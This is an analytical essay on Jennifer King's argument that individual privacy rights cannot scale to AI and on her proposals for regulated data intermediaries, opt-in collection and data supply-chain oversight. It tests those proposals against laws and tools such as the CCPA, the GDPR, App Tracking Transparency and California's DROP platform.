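# Jennifer King's proposals for data intermediaries and collective data governance

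## Why King argues that individual privacy rights cannot scale to AI

Jennifer King, Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), holds a doctorate in information science from the University of California, Berkeley, and studies what people understand about online privacy and how interface design can manipulate their choices. Privacy statutes give each person rights against each company, and King thinks nobody can use such rights often enough, or against enough of the right companies, to withstand the demand for data that AI has created. She proposes that consumers delegate their data rights to regulated data intermediaries. These are third parties that manage the relation between people who hold rights over data and the organisations that want to use it, and they may decide or negotiate for those people.

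King makes the case most fully in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), a white paper she wrote with Caroline Meinhardt, then HAI's policy research manager. King and Meinhardt suggest that companies collect personal data only from people who opt in, that regulators oversee the supply chain of data that feeds AI systems, and that policymakers support data intermediaries and the technical standards those intermediaries would need.

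Under opt-in collection, digital services would reverse the present default by setting every account to its strongest privacy option and letting users loosen it. The proposal follows the example of Apple's App Tracking Transparency, an iPhone feature that asks people, when they first open an app, whether it may track them across other apps and websites. King and Meinhardt cite an industry-wide refusal rate of about 70%. In an interview the following month, Stanford HAI's *Privacy in an AI Era* (2024), King cited marketing-industry estimates of 80% to 90%. Under the supply-chain suggestion, developers would have to document where their training data (the material from which an AI model learns) came from and, if it relates to individuals, whether those individuals consented.

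### Rights that date from the 1970s

Most modern privacy law descends from the Fair Information Practices (FIPs), which a US government advisory committee published in 1973. The committee proposed that no organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record contained about them and how it was used, correct it, and stop information they had given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Organisations that kept records should ensure that the data were reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

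The FIPs' drafters had government in mind. A state needs records to collect taxes or run a census, so they took data collection for granted, regulated what came after it, and included no right to refuse it. King and Meinhardt note that the drafters largely ignored private firms, partly because people then assumed that no firm could ever gather as much data as a government.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, turns these principles into enforceable rights to receive notice, to see, correct, delete or transfer one's data, and to object to its use. It also places duties on companies whether or not anyone complains. Data minimisation restricts collection to what a stated purpose requires, and purpose limitation forbids reuse incompatible with that purpose. A company must also have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Consent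 is the strictest ground, and "legitimate interest" is the most flexible, since it covers data companies need for their business activities, provided the processing does not seriously affect people's rights.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), as amended, lets residents see, correct and delete the data a business holds about them and tell it to stop selling or sharing that data. The United States has no comparable federal law. Federal policy has relied on notice and consent, a diluted version of the FIPs that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed in 1998. A company posts a privacy policy and treats a person's use of the service as agreement to its terms. The policy does not have to protect privacy, and a company can use it to announce that it will sell the data to anyone.

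### From one record-keeper to thousands

All of these rights assume that a person knows who holds their data and meant to deal with that holder. This assumption fits a taxpayer dealing with a tax office fairly well, but it fits a smartphone owner badly, because people now have to manage "hundreds, even thousands" of digital relationships, according to King and Meinhardt. They call the result privacy self-management, a term they take from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. It means that the law leaves each person to protect their own privacy by exercising rights and choices. They also take the line that "control does not scale" from another law professor, Woodrow Hartzog.

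Hartzog develops this thought in *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control*, an essay for IAI News. He argues that companies use the appeal of personal control to push the risks of data collection back onto people, who may then face thousands of ongoing decisions that they are badly placed to make. He recommends saving individual control for where it works best and holding companies accountable for the rest, whereas King's intermediaries would leave control with individuals and exercise it on their behalf. A reader could therefore accept Hartzog's premise and still doubt King's remedy.

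Under the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, websites had to ask visitors about cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser and let advertisers follow it from site to site. People saw these requests on one website after another, and the prompt was the same whether the risk was trivial or serious. King and Meinhardt regard the resulting annoyance and confusion as proof that site-by-site consent cannot work at scale.

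They don't estimate how many hours this would take. As an illustration, if someone deals with 300 companies and spends 10 minutes on a request to each, exercising one right once takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. The total depends on these assumptions, and a person who cares about only 30 of those companies needs five hours, which is tedious but possible.

The burden also depends on how often people must repeat the work, which King overstates. She told Stanford HAI in March 2024 that Californians would have to repeat their "do not sell" requests every two years because the opt-outs are not permanent, and the white paper likewise describes the original law as giving an opt-out for "two-year cycles". But Section 1798.120, as it appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, sets no expiry date and bars a business that has received an opt-out from selling or sharing the person's data unless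 that person later consents.

The law's time limit applies to the company, which must wait at least 12 months before requesting permission to resume sales (*Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.135*). The same period appears in Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), so a later amendment does not explain the discrepancy. The California Attorney General's *Following Data Privacy Day* (2025) describes the same rule to consumers, and the state regulator's current rules, CPPA (2026), apply it to a hypothetical shopper, Noelle, whose browser has sent an automatic opt-out to an online retailer.

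The correction reduces the burden but doesn't remove it. In King's version, the person in the illustration would spend 50 hours every other year. Under the statute, they spend 50 hours once, plus more time whenever they start dealing with a new company, and any of the 300 companies may ask for their consent after a year.

### Data that has already gone, and collectors nobody knows

People can use their rights to see, correct and delete data only once a company has it, so even a diligent person mostly acts too late. AI training makes that delay a bigger problem. In their issue brief *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) review methods for making a trained model "unlearn" particular data and find significant limitations. The only certain way to remove the data is to retrain the model without it, which at present is immensely expensive. The FTC has made companies delete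 both data and models in a few cases where they had misled customers or used customers' data without consent. King and Saade think that remedy is unlikely where a developer has scraped public web pages.

Scraping raises a harder problem, because people do not know who has their data. Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a database of more than four million facial images for training face-recognition systems, partly from old photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019, *New York Times* reporters traced pictures of young children in the database to the people who had posted them, many of whom were the children's parents. None had known the pictures were there, so more free time would not have helped them, because they did not know there was anyone to contact. Data brokers create the same problem, because they buy and sell personal information without dealing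 with the people it describes.

A model can infer a person's likely traits from demographic patterns or from what relatives and friends have posted. It may therefore produce a fact that the person never disclosed, and the person may have no record to delete. Such effects of one person's data on others are called data externalities.

King and Meinhardt also worry about harm to groups, from systems that sort people by group membership when employers hire, insurers set rates or police decide whom to watch. King's example in the interview is a tool Amazon built to screen job applicants, which turned out to be biased against women. A woman who had withdrawn her data from the training set would still have faced that bias when she applied.

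### Labour and scope

King and Meinhardt tend to make two claims together. The labour claim is that individual rights require too many requests from one person. The scope claim is that some harms would remain even if everyone had unlimited time, because no individual request can address them. Cookie prompts and the 50 hours support the labour claim, while the hiring tool supports the scope claim. MegaFace falls between the two. If developers had a duty to disclose their sources, it would become an ordinary problem of labour, but without that duty individual requests can't address it.

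The two claims need different remedies. Software that filed all 300 requests overnight would completely answer the labour claim but leave the hiring tool unchanged. The scope claim requires either rules that bind companies regardless of what any individual does or a body with authority to act on behalf of many people. King and Meinhardt cite the legal theorist Salomé Viljoen on the need for collective institutions. The scope claim therefore supports direct regulation at least as strongly as it supports intermediaries, and the white paper's other two suggestions are direct regulation.

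A defender of the GDPR could object that this underestimates existing law. Data minimisation and purpose limitation already bind companies even when nobody files a request, so a regulator who enforced them firmly could prevent much of the harm. King calls such rules "critical and necessary" but questions how a regulator would apply them. Nobody has agreed how much data is too much, and a company such as Amazon or Google does so many different things that it can justify collecting a great deal. That is a fair worry about weak enforcement and vague standards, but it does not show that these two principles fail to scale in the way that individual requests do.

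### Chatbots as a test case

King has since gathered evidence on how these rights work for chatbot users. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), she and four co-authors studied the privacy policies of six US developers that by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They took each company's main policy as it stood in May 2025, followed the links to sub-policies, and opened new accounts to find any other documents that the sign-up screens and settings pointed to. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the CCPA, with some from the GDPR and new ones for AI training, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

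King and her colleagues concluded that all six developers they studied appear to train their models on users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose policies do not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who opted in until August 2025, when it announced that it would switch to an opt-out.

| Developer (chatbot) | Basis for the finding on default training | Way to opt out |
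|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Notice in the chat interface | Not specified |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Policy, after the 2025 switch | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | Policy | Coded as yes, but the text finds no clear route |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Policy | Not specified |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Policy | Yes |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Policy | Yes |

The study is inconsistent about Google. Its summary table lists an opt-out mechanism for the company, but its discussion groups Google with Meta as companies that do not clearly explain how to opt out. "Not specified" means that the policies either did not mention an opt-out or were ambiguous about it. This is a weaker claim than King and Saade's later statement that at least two major chatbots offer no opt-out at all.

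Individual rights should be easy to exercise with chatbots, because the user knows the company, has an account with it and chose to start the conversation. Even so, the researchers had to read at least six OpenAI documents to learn what the company did with chats, and they found cross-checking them hard even as specialists. Managing a handful of settings takes far less than 50 hours, so the study provides little evidence about the sheer volume of choices. It provides better evidence that people cannot easily find out what they would be refusing, and that most will end up with the default. The default matters because Anthropic keeps chats for five years unless the user has opted out of training, in which case it keeps them for thirty days.

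The study examines companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices, and several of those policies changed during the research. It mostly doesn't cover scraped data, which also falls largely outside the CCPA because the Act excludes most publicly available information.

King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, which is the default King wants for everyone. They describe the different treatment of businesses and individual users as a two-tiered system but do not investigate its cause. Bargaining power is an obvious candidate. A firm buying access for thousands of employees can take its contract elsewhere, while a single user who objects to the terms has little to bargain with.

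## How a data intermediary would act for its members

King proposes a body that bargains for many users together, because a user alone is in a weak position. She arrived at this idea through a project on the future of consent, which she proposed in 2019 to the World Economic Forum, an organisation that brings together large companies, governments and researchers. In a May 2020 talk, which Scott summarises in *Event recap* (2020), she described two of the ideas under discussion. Personal user agents would be software that coordinates a person's privacy choices "much like a password manager". Data trusts would move ownership of data, particularly genetic data, from individuals to communities.

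The World Economic Forum's *Redesigning Data Privacy* (2020) followed in July and proposed both ideas for further work. King notes in her own summary of the project, also titled *Redesigning Data Privacy*, that its contributors generally thought incentives more powerful than prohibitions. A Forum task force then combined the two ideas in *Advancing Digital Agency* (2022). Anne Josephine Flanagan of the Forum was the lead author, and King was one of 24 co-authors, alongside employees of Meta, Mastercard and Novartis. The task force published its findings as collective views, which individual members did not necessarily share.

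That same week, King argued for intermediaries under her own name in a Stanford HAI essay, *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022). She did so again with Meinhardt in the third suggestion of the 2024 white paper.

### Six forms, and who answers to whom

The World Economic Forum's task force defines data intermediaries broadly enough to include those that only pass information along and the contractors that ran vaccine passports during the Covid-19 pandemic. Powar, Janssen and colleagues add a purpose, describing "a family of approaches" meant to rebalance power between outside users of data and the people the data is about. The UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) gives much the same purpose.

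The task force distinguishes six forms:

| Form | Who decides how the data are used | Who owes what to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Data steward | An official or team, often inside the organisation that holds the data | Responsible handling, sometimes under a professional code; some stewards serve a community instead |
| Digital fiduciary | A person or body that helps individual clients, as a doctor or lawyer does | Care and loyalty to each client |
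| Data trust | A trustee, to the extent that members delegate | Under trust law, care and loyalty to the beneficiaries; under contract law, whatever the contract promises |
| Data cooperative | The members, who pool their data and take it with them when they leave | Members owe one another what they have agreed |
| Data collaborative | Organisations, typically companies sharing data with public bodies or public-interest groups | The organisations owe one another the agreed terms; the form adds no duty to the people the data describe |
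| Data commons | Members with equal rights to a single, indivisible resource | Members owe compliance with common rules; the data stay when a member leaves |

A chief data officer who acts as steward for their employer is hardly a third party, so that form doesn't fit the task force's own definition well.

King endorses data intermediaries in general but does not choose a particular form. In her March 2024 interview with Stanford HAI, she listed every form in the table except the digital fiduciary and said that intermediaries would be harder to build for consumers than between businesses. The white paper allows for-profit, non-profit and publicly owned intermediaries.

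Fewer kinds of intermediary meet her other requirements, though. She wants intermediaries to owe fiduciary duties (legal duties to act with care and loyalty in the interest of the person served), and a collaborative owes none to the people its data describes. She also wants individuals to keep control, which is hard to reconcile with a commons from which nobody can withdraw their data. A digital fiduciary who serves clients one at a time would be loyal but would have no more bargaining power than the client. A data trust, or perhaps a cooperative whose managers owe fiduciary duties to its members, comes closest to what she describes.

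### From joining to payment

King's essay gives the example of someone who has had their genome sequenced. They want to use it for personalised medicine and a consumer DNA-analysis service, but are uncomfortable handing their DNA to several organisations. They join an intermediary, which gives those companies access to the genome while the member keeps their rights over it. The intermediary can also open the data to research projects that meet the member's criteria. The essay doesn't explain the mechanics further, but the task force describes most of them.

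The member first states preferences, for example that hospitals may use the genome for treatment and universities for cancer research, but that no insurer may see it. Caroline Louveaux, Mastercard's chief privacy officer and a member of the task force, says the intermediary would then read the privacy notices and decide whether to share data based on the member's preferences (quoted in Di Caro and Hillyer, 2022, *Data intermediaries are key to ensuring digital agency and privacy*).

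The task force concedes that this "merely displaces" notice and consent. Members still have to understand the arrangement when they join and be able to revoke it later. The task force therefore suggests building a delay into sign-up, because a seamless process leaves no time for suspicion or second thoughts.

Next, the intermediary pools the member's rights with those of its other members, so that it can bargain with the authority to grant or refuse access for all of them. It does not have to pool the data itself, since each genome could stay in a separate digital vault.

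That authority gives the intermediary its leverage in negotiations. Consider a hypothetical service with 50 million users that earns $20 a year from each user's data. If one user rejects its terms, the company loses $20 a year, which is less than it would cost to hear the objection. An intermediary that speaks for 10 million users controls 20% of the data, worth $200 million a year, so the company has good reason to negotiate.

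The 20% figure assumes that members act together. King and Meinhardt want the intermediary both to follow each individual's preferences and to provide the strength of collective bargaining, and these aims can conflict. Suppose 6 million of the 10 million members have already said they accept the company's usual terms. If the intermediary respects their choice, it can withhold only 4 million people's data, or 8%. To threaten to withhold the full 20%, it must be able to refuse on behalf of members who would have agreed, much as a union can call out workers who voted against a strike.

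King and Meinhardt do not say how members would make such a decision. A data trust could settle this in its founding terms, which set how much power members give the trustee.

Once the parties agree, the intermediary issues a licence. In the genome example, the DNA company could send its analysis to the member's vault, run it there and receive only the result. If data have to leave the vault, the intermediary could attach the member's permissions in a form the recipient's systems can read. This is called data permissioning, and King and Meinhardt expect intermediaries to grow very slowly without it.

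The engineering association IEEE published a standard for machine-readable personal privacy terms, nicknamed MyTerms, in January 2026, according to ProjectVRM, which promotes tools that help customers manage their dealings with businesses. People can use the standard to state their terms, but the terms apply only if a company agrees to them.

The intermediary would then track who used the genome and for what purpose, and it could notify the member each time. This is easiest with a vault, where every request passes through the intermediary. If a company holds its own copy, the intermediary has to rely on audits or the company's word. The task force favours specialised arbitration for disputes, since national courts are poorly suited to large numbers of small cross-border claims.

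Members could benefit through a fee, a useful service or a contribution to research they care about. King wants these benefits to be more direct than the free online services people now receive in exchange for their data.

The example also shows a limit of following individual preferences. A genome reveals a good deal about the member's brothers and sisters, who may never have joined, so even a well-negotiated licence can affect people who had no say in it. King's 2020 suggestion of community-level trusts for genetic data suits this problem better than an agent that follows one person's instructions. The task force quotes a legal definition under which a data trust may serve "a wider group of stakeholders" than the people who entrusted their data to it, so such a trust could take the siblings' interests into account.

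### Why King prefers licences to sales

King and Meinhardt want regulated intermediaries to license people's data, so that people receive any direct benefit and still control how others use it. Andrew Yang made paying people for their data part of his 2020 US presidential campaign, and start-ups have offered to buy data directly from users. King and Meinhardt think this approach usually amounts to selling the data. The seller gains a little money at first and may then lose control of the data for good.

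A buyer who owns a copy of a person's genome could resell it to an insurer years later, and the person cannot change their DNA. A licence can instead limit the use to one analysis and forbid any transfer.

People also tend to do badly when they sell their data individually. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine a bank whose app offers customers a small one-off discount if they let it track what they do in other apps. The discount may look reasonable to each customer, but once enough of them accept, the bank has a detailed view of its customers' lives, and its potential profit far exceeds what it paid. An intermediary could bargain over the value of the customers' combined data.

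Agreeing on that value would be difficult. Pasquale and Carter consider a rule requiring companies to pay people 66% of the value of their data, and they expect companies to hire experts to minimise the share of profits attributed to data.

Revoking a licence protects members less when their data has been used to train AI than when it is held in an ordinary database, because trained models cannot reliably unlearn data. For AI training, most of the protection therefore has to come from the terms agreed beforehand.

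### Whom the intermediary serves

King and Meinhardt quote the task force's definition, in which intermediaries act on the "shared interests of the relevant parties". Elsewhere the task force says that intermediaries are responsible for acting for both sides of an exchange. That describes a broker, who mainly wants the deal to go through. King wants the intermediary to be closer to an advocate, and fiduciary duties would make it one.

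The task force separates these duties from the general legal duty not to harm others:

- The fiduciary duty of care requires the intermediary to act prudently towards the person who relies on it. An intermediary that left genomes on a poorly secured server would breach this duty.
- The "thin" duty of loyalty forbids conflicts of interest. An intermediary would breach it by taking a secret commission from the DNA company.
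- The "thick" duty of loyalty requires it to promote the person's best interests. An honest intermediary could still breach this one, for instance by accepting the company's first offer when it could have obtained better terms.

These duties usually come with duties of confidentiality and good faith. All of them arise from the relationship between the intermediary and its members, not from ownership of the data, so they can continue after the contract ends, just as a lawyer must keep a former client's secrets. Legislators could impose them by statute, or intermediaries could accept them by signing contracts, seeking voluntary certification or joining a licensed profession.

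An intermediary bound only by thin loyalty could avoid every conflict of interest and still do very little for its members. Thick loyalty requires it to press their case, and the leverage King describes is useful to members only if their intermediary has that obligation.

King and Meinhardt argue that lawmakers shouldn't simply place the same duties on the platforms, because a platform's interests will always be in tension with its customers'. A company that earns money by using personal data would have to give up revenue whenever a customer was better off withholding that data. An independent body need not have that conflict.

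A data intermediary that took a percentage of every licence fee would profit from more sharing. The task force therefore suggests that intermediaries earn their income mainly from managing data and from added services, not from using the data. It is hard to know whether enough people would pay for such services.

### Valexander, a trusted digital agent

An intermediary with 10 million members cannot ask each of them about every request. King's preferred solution is the trusted digital agent, software that applies a person's data-sharing preferences across many services and may negotiate for them. The task force works through a prototype it calls Valexander.

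Valexander would draw on the person's earlier choices, the circumstances in which they made them, facts such as their age and goals, and the choices of its many other users. It would also need information on who runs each service, how the service makes money, and what data it needs and why. The task force suggests putting this information in public registers, so that rival agents would compete on the quality of their decisions rather than on privileged access to information.

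Valexander's business model must not depend on the services with which it shares data. Valexander must also be able to explain why it shared data with one service and refused another. A person would have to approve sensitive or crucial sharing, which would presumably include a genome, and could reverse an automatic decision or reset the profile it was based on. People could also move to a competing agent and keep their preferences, as they can keep a phone number when they change network. The task force leaves a partnership of public bodies, companies and members of the public to decide which cases need human approval.

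Neutrality may be the hardest of these conditions to enforce. Pasquale and Carter warn that data-hungry companies could build lenient agents and promote them heavily. Companies that run app stores could push stricter agents down the rankings. Richard Whitt, a member of the task force who heads the GLIA Foundation, argued at the report's launch that a personal AI should be the front end of a fiduciary or trust. Members would then have a legal body to hold responsible if the software served someone else's interests.

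The law is a more immediate obstacle. When Valexander consults its user's earlier choices, or other people's, it is guessing what the user would accept. The task force warns that most privacy regimes do not currently permit many arrangements of this kind, because valid consent has to be specific and meaningful. For now, it advises against inferring consent that a person has not explicitly given. It calls a fully automated system, in which permissions carry over from one use to the next, "scary and amazing" and says this would arguably be close to having no data protection beyond the safeguards its designers build in.

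Refusals are much less of a problem, because an agent that wrongly declines a request may deprive its user of a convenience but does not give a permission the user never granted. Pasquale and Carter expect early consumer agents to concentrate on turning down objectionable terms without negotiating better ones. They cite CLAUDETTE, a program trained on 50 consumer contracts, which by 2019 could detect about 80% of potentially unfair clauses. Generative AI now lets people explain in ordinary language what they want to avoid. An agent limited to refusals would meet part of King's aim without new consent law, though members would still need a negotiator to get better terms than the company offers.

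### Rules for intermediaries, and a proposal to move the data

The task force asks governments to give people a legal right to delegate, so that they could exercise their data rights through an intermediary. Companies could not delay or interfere with a request on the grounds that it came from a third party. The ACCESS Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, contained such a right. Governments would also need to make data portability work in practice and decide what happens to members' data if an intermediary becomes insolvent. The task force wants strong regulators and supervised trials in which intermediaries could test new methods. It also raises the possibility of requiring a warrant before public authorities can obtain data from an intermediary.

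Businesses would adopt common technical formats and support certification. They would also plan for demands from police and intelligence agencies, possibly by encrypting data so that even the intermediary could not read it. Such encryption would protect members but rule out services that require the intermediary to read the data.

Two of these proposals could conflict with loyalty to members. The task force suggests that intermediaries that voluntarily accept fiduciary duties might, in limited circumstances, face less legal liability. This could attract new intermediaries, but it could also leave members with less recourse when an intermediary fails them. One model for certification would forbid intermediaries to discriminate between companies that want to offer data services. Read strictly, this rule would stop an intermediary from turning away a company its members distrust. A looser reading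 would avoid the problem by letting members set conditions that apply equally to every company.

In her essay, King makes the more drastic suggestion that the law require large companies to "divest themselves of our personal data", which a trusted third party would then manage on people's behalf. This would stop those companies from making money from data without consent, and it might compensate people for uses of their data far beyond a company's original reason for collecting it.

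Divestiture would strengthen the intermediary's position in the negotiation. In the example of the 50 million users, the company keeps everything it has already collected and can wait while the intermediary recruits members. After divestiture, the company would have to ask for access to its old data as well as new data, and the intermediary would have data to withhold before it had built up its membership.

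King does not specify which companies or data the requirement would cover, or who would choose the third party. A retailer needs its customers' addresses to deliver their orders, so the law would have to separate the data a service needs from the data it only exploits. King sees the same difficulty in data minimisation. The third party would also hold a great deal of personal information in one place, so any failure of care would do more damage. The white paper's third suggestion does not repeat this requirement.

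## What existing tools and laws show about delegating data rights

Several tools and laws already let people delegate part of the work of protecting their data. Most let the delegate only refuse on a person's behalf, so they are decent evidence about whether people will delegate and whether companies will comply, but poor evidence about collective bargaining.

| Tool or law | What people hand over | Who acts for them | Can the delegate bargain? |
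|---|---|---|---|
| App Tracking Transparency | Enforcement of a choice they make app by app | Apple | No |
| Opt-out signals, such as Global Privacy Control | A standing refusal to let websites sell or share their data | A browser or browser extension | No |
| WebChoices | "Do not sell" requests to 97 companies | An advertising trade group | No |
| Permission Slip | Opt-out and deletion requests | Consumer Reports, a non-profit | No |
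| DROP | A standing deletion request to every registered data broker | The State of California | No |
| Data cooperatives under EU law | Negotiation over terms | An organisation its members form | Yes, but each member still decides whether to consent |
| Consumer AI agents | Whole tasks, such as shopping | Software that a company usually runs | Possibly, though it may favour that company |

### Defaults and signals

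iPhone owners delegate very little to Apple under App Tracking Transparency. They still decide whether each app may track them, while Apple prompts them for the decision and withholds the phone's advertising identifier from any app they refuse.

The two refusal rates King has cited, about 70% and 80% to 90%, may be compatible, because iPhone owners can set the phone to reject all tracking requests without displaying them. If, for example, 40 of 100 owners do this and 42 of the other 60 refuse when they see a request, the refusal rate would be 70% among owners who saw a request and 82% among all owners.

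The change over time is more informative than either figure. Apple had previously put a similar option in the iPhone's settings, where few people used it. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Without Remedy* that adoption rose sharply once Apple replaced it with the present prompt. They take this as evidence against the "privacy paradox", the argument that people say they value privacy but their behaviour shows they don't. It is good evidence that design matters. But saying no to Apple's prompt has no visible downside, so the result doesn't show whether people would pay an intermediary or give up a service on its advice.

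An opt-out signal spares people from answering the same question at every website. California already requires businesses to obey such signals, so the main obstacle has been getting browsers to send them. When King spoke to Stanford HAI in March 2024, Firefox and Brave had a signal built in, but Chrome, Safari and Edge did not. California has since passed AB 566, which requires browser developers to support opt-out signals by January 2027.

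AB 566 requires browsers to offer a setting that people can switch on, but it does not require them to switch it on by default or to ask about it as prominently as Apple does. Apple's experience suggests that take-up will depend heavily on where browser makers put the setting. Even if everyone used it, websites could still collect data for their own use, because the signal it sends only forbids them to sell or share data.

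### Sending requests on someone's behalf

California law also lets people appoint an authorised agent to send privacy requests for them. Consumer Reports does this through its Permission Slip app, and companies such as DeleteMe and Optery offer similar services. Gueorguieva and colleagues suspect that these services partly explain why a few data brokers receive far more requests than most, but they could not check because most of the services do not publish a full list of the companies they contact. Among brokers that published figures for 2024, the median received 3,268 requests and the highest reported more than 29 million.

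They had more success with WebChoices, a tool run by the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry trade group. It sends "do not sell" requests to 97 companies from one page, and the researchers identified 48 of them as registered brokers. Brokers in WebChoices received 58% more such requests on average than other brokers, about 633,000 compared with 400,000. That fits the idea that people send more requests when it is easier to do so, but a single outlier could explain much of the gap. One broker with 10 million requests would add about 208,000 to the average of a group of 48. WebChoices may also include better-known brokers. It is an example of how a delegate can save people work without being loyal to them, since it belongs to the industry whose data use they are trying to limit.

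What happens when a request arrives matters just as much. Gueorguieva, King and their colleagues examined the websites of all 522 data brokers registered in California in 2025, then tested the request process at a sample of 250. They weighted the sample's results to represent the whole registry:

- 43% of brokers did not let people exercise all six of their rights under the CCPA.
- 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder, such as making people enter the same information on several forms. One broker required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.
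- 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where California law forbids it.

The study's best-known finding is that only 9% of brokers published all the required figures on the requests they had received. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) describes this more broadly, as the share "fully complying with the law". Brokers that published figures generally reported fulfilling more than 80% of requests, but 45% of brokers published nothing, and those may well be the worse performers.

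Identity checks are a particular problem for delegation. California's regulations let a company that receives a deletion request from an agent ask the person to verify their identity directly or confirm that they appointed the agent. These checks protect people from impostors but return some of the work to the person who delegated it. One of the researchers received a verification email from a company whose name matched none of the brokers they had contacted. Someone who had left everything to an agent might reasonably have deleted the email. The California regulator has begun to act on unnecessary checks, and in March 2026 it fined Ford $375,703 for demanding verification from people who had asked the company not to sell their data.

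### DROP: one request to every registered broker

California's 2023 Delete Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which residents can use instead of the brokers' own forms. Residents have been able to submit requests since 1 January 2026. Brokers had to begin processing those requests on 1 August, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026).

A person first uses a system run by a separate state agency to prove that they live in California. They then enter a few identifiers, such as their name, email address and phone number, and can add their car's identification number or their phone's advertising ID. DROP hashes these identifiers, converting them into scrambled codes. Brokers hash their own records the same way and look for matches, so the state can act for people without collecting the profiles it tells brokers to delete.

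The CCPA's deletion right covers only data a business collected from the person, but a Delete Act request made through DROP covers data from other sources and any inferences drawn from it. The advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse explains that a broker that later reacquires the person's information must delete it again in the next cycle and may not sell new information about them. Some data remain exempt, including public records and information people gave the broker directly.

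DROP therefore largely solves the labour problem for this one industry. Without it, sending separate requests to the more than 650 registered brokers would take a person about 108 hours at ten minutes each, and they would have to keep checking for new brokers.

More than 155,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by 20 January, according to Parab and Katre. *DROP FAQ* (2026), published by CalPrivacy, the state privacy regulator that runs the platform, puts the total at more than 550,000 by the beginning of October. That is rapid growth for a government privacy service, but the total is only about 1.4% of the state's population. Most Californians have not signed up even for a free tool that takes a few minutes, which is a reason to expect modest uptake of an intermediary that members have to find, understand and possibly pay for.

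Among those who signed up, 99% had information deleted by at least one broker and 70% by at least 100. CalPrivacy says these results cover the first three months of processing, although it published them only about two months after processing began. The results are encouraging but rely on what brokers report to the platform, and they don't show what share of the records brokers held was actually deleted. A broker that searches carelessly can report that it found no record. In June, the news organisation behind The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help it independently test whether brokers comply.

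Brokers have a strong financial reason to act on deletion requests, because those that fail to may face penalties of $200 per request per day, Mondaq reports. At that rate, ignoring 10,000 valid requests for 30 days could cost $60 million. Brokers face no fine for failing to publish figures on the requests they receive, which Gueorguieva and colleagues think helps explain why so few published them.

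It is too early to know how firmly CalPrivacy will use these powers. The law firm Fenwick notes that the agency's earlier Delete Act cases were mostly against companies that had not registered, including a marketing firm it fined $56,600 in December 2025. Such cases matter for DROP because the platform sends requests only to registered brokers. The agency plans to review brokers' first 90 days of processing, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), and independent audits begin in 2028. Industry representatives have asked for limited enforcement in the first year, but lawmakers have passed a bill that would shorten the processing cycle from 45 days to 30, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

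DROP's power comes entirely from statute. A broker would have to obey even if only one person had signed up, so having 550,000 people on the platform adds no leverage. Brokers' registration fees also fund DROP, a source of income that King's intermediaries lack. Fenwick puts the fee at $6,000 a year, so 650 brokers contribute about $3.9 million. DROP is good evidence that people can delegate refusal when the law backs it, but it provides almost no evidence on whether an intermediary could negotiate better terms by representing many people.

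DROP's effect on AI is also limited. The state's 2026 registry lists 32 brokers that sell data to developers of generative AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). But King and Saade think that brokered data may not currently be a main source of training material. DROP does not cover the web pages developers scrape or the chats they collect from their own users.

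### Moving data, and regulating those who manage it

An intermediary that negotiates access to data also needs a way to obtain it. Article 20 of the GDPR appears to provide one, because it lets people get a machine-readable copy of the data they have given a company and pass it to another company.

The GDPR's right to data portability has done little to help people leave a social network. It covers only data that a company processes by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract, which excludes data processed on the basis of legitimate interest. It also excludes what the company has inferred. A company has to transfer data directly to another service only where this is "technically feasible", and it does not have to make its systems compatible. A person can therefore end up with a large file of posts and photographs that no rival service can use. Much of a social network's value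 also involves other people, whom a departing user cannot bring along, and Article 20 does not allow a transfer to harm their rights.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, is more useful for delegation. It requires them to give users, and third parties that users authorise, continuous, real-time access to the users' data. An intermediary could use that access, but it would receive a copy of the data and the platform would keep the original.

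Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has tried to avoid that problem with Solid, a set of technical standards. People keep their data in personal online stores called pods, and apps ask for permission to read or change it. A person could in principle switch apps without moving their data. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, took over stewardship of Solid in 2024. The technology could supply the digital vaults that King's intermediaries would need, but it cannot make large platforms use them, and a social network that earns money from its own copy of people's data has little reason to give it up.

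The EU has also written rules for intermediaries. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires providers of what it calls data intermediation services to notify a national authority before they begin work. Providers may not use the data they handle for their own purposes, and they must run the service through a legal entity separate from their other business. A provider that helps individuals exercise their rights must act in those individuals' best interests. These requirements resemble the independence and loyalty that King wants from intermediaries.

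The Act also recognises data cooperatives that negotiate terms for their members before the members consent. Each member still consents individually, so a European cooperative could advise members to hold out against a company's usual terms, but it could not refuse those terms for them.

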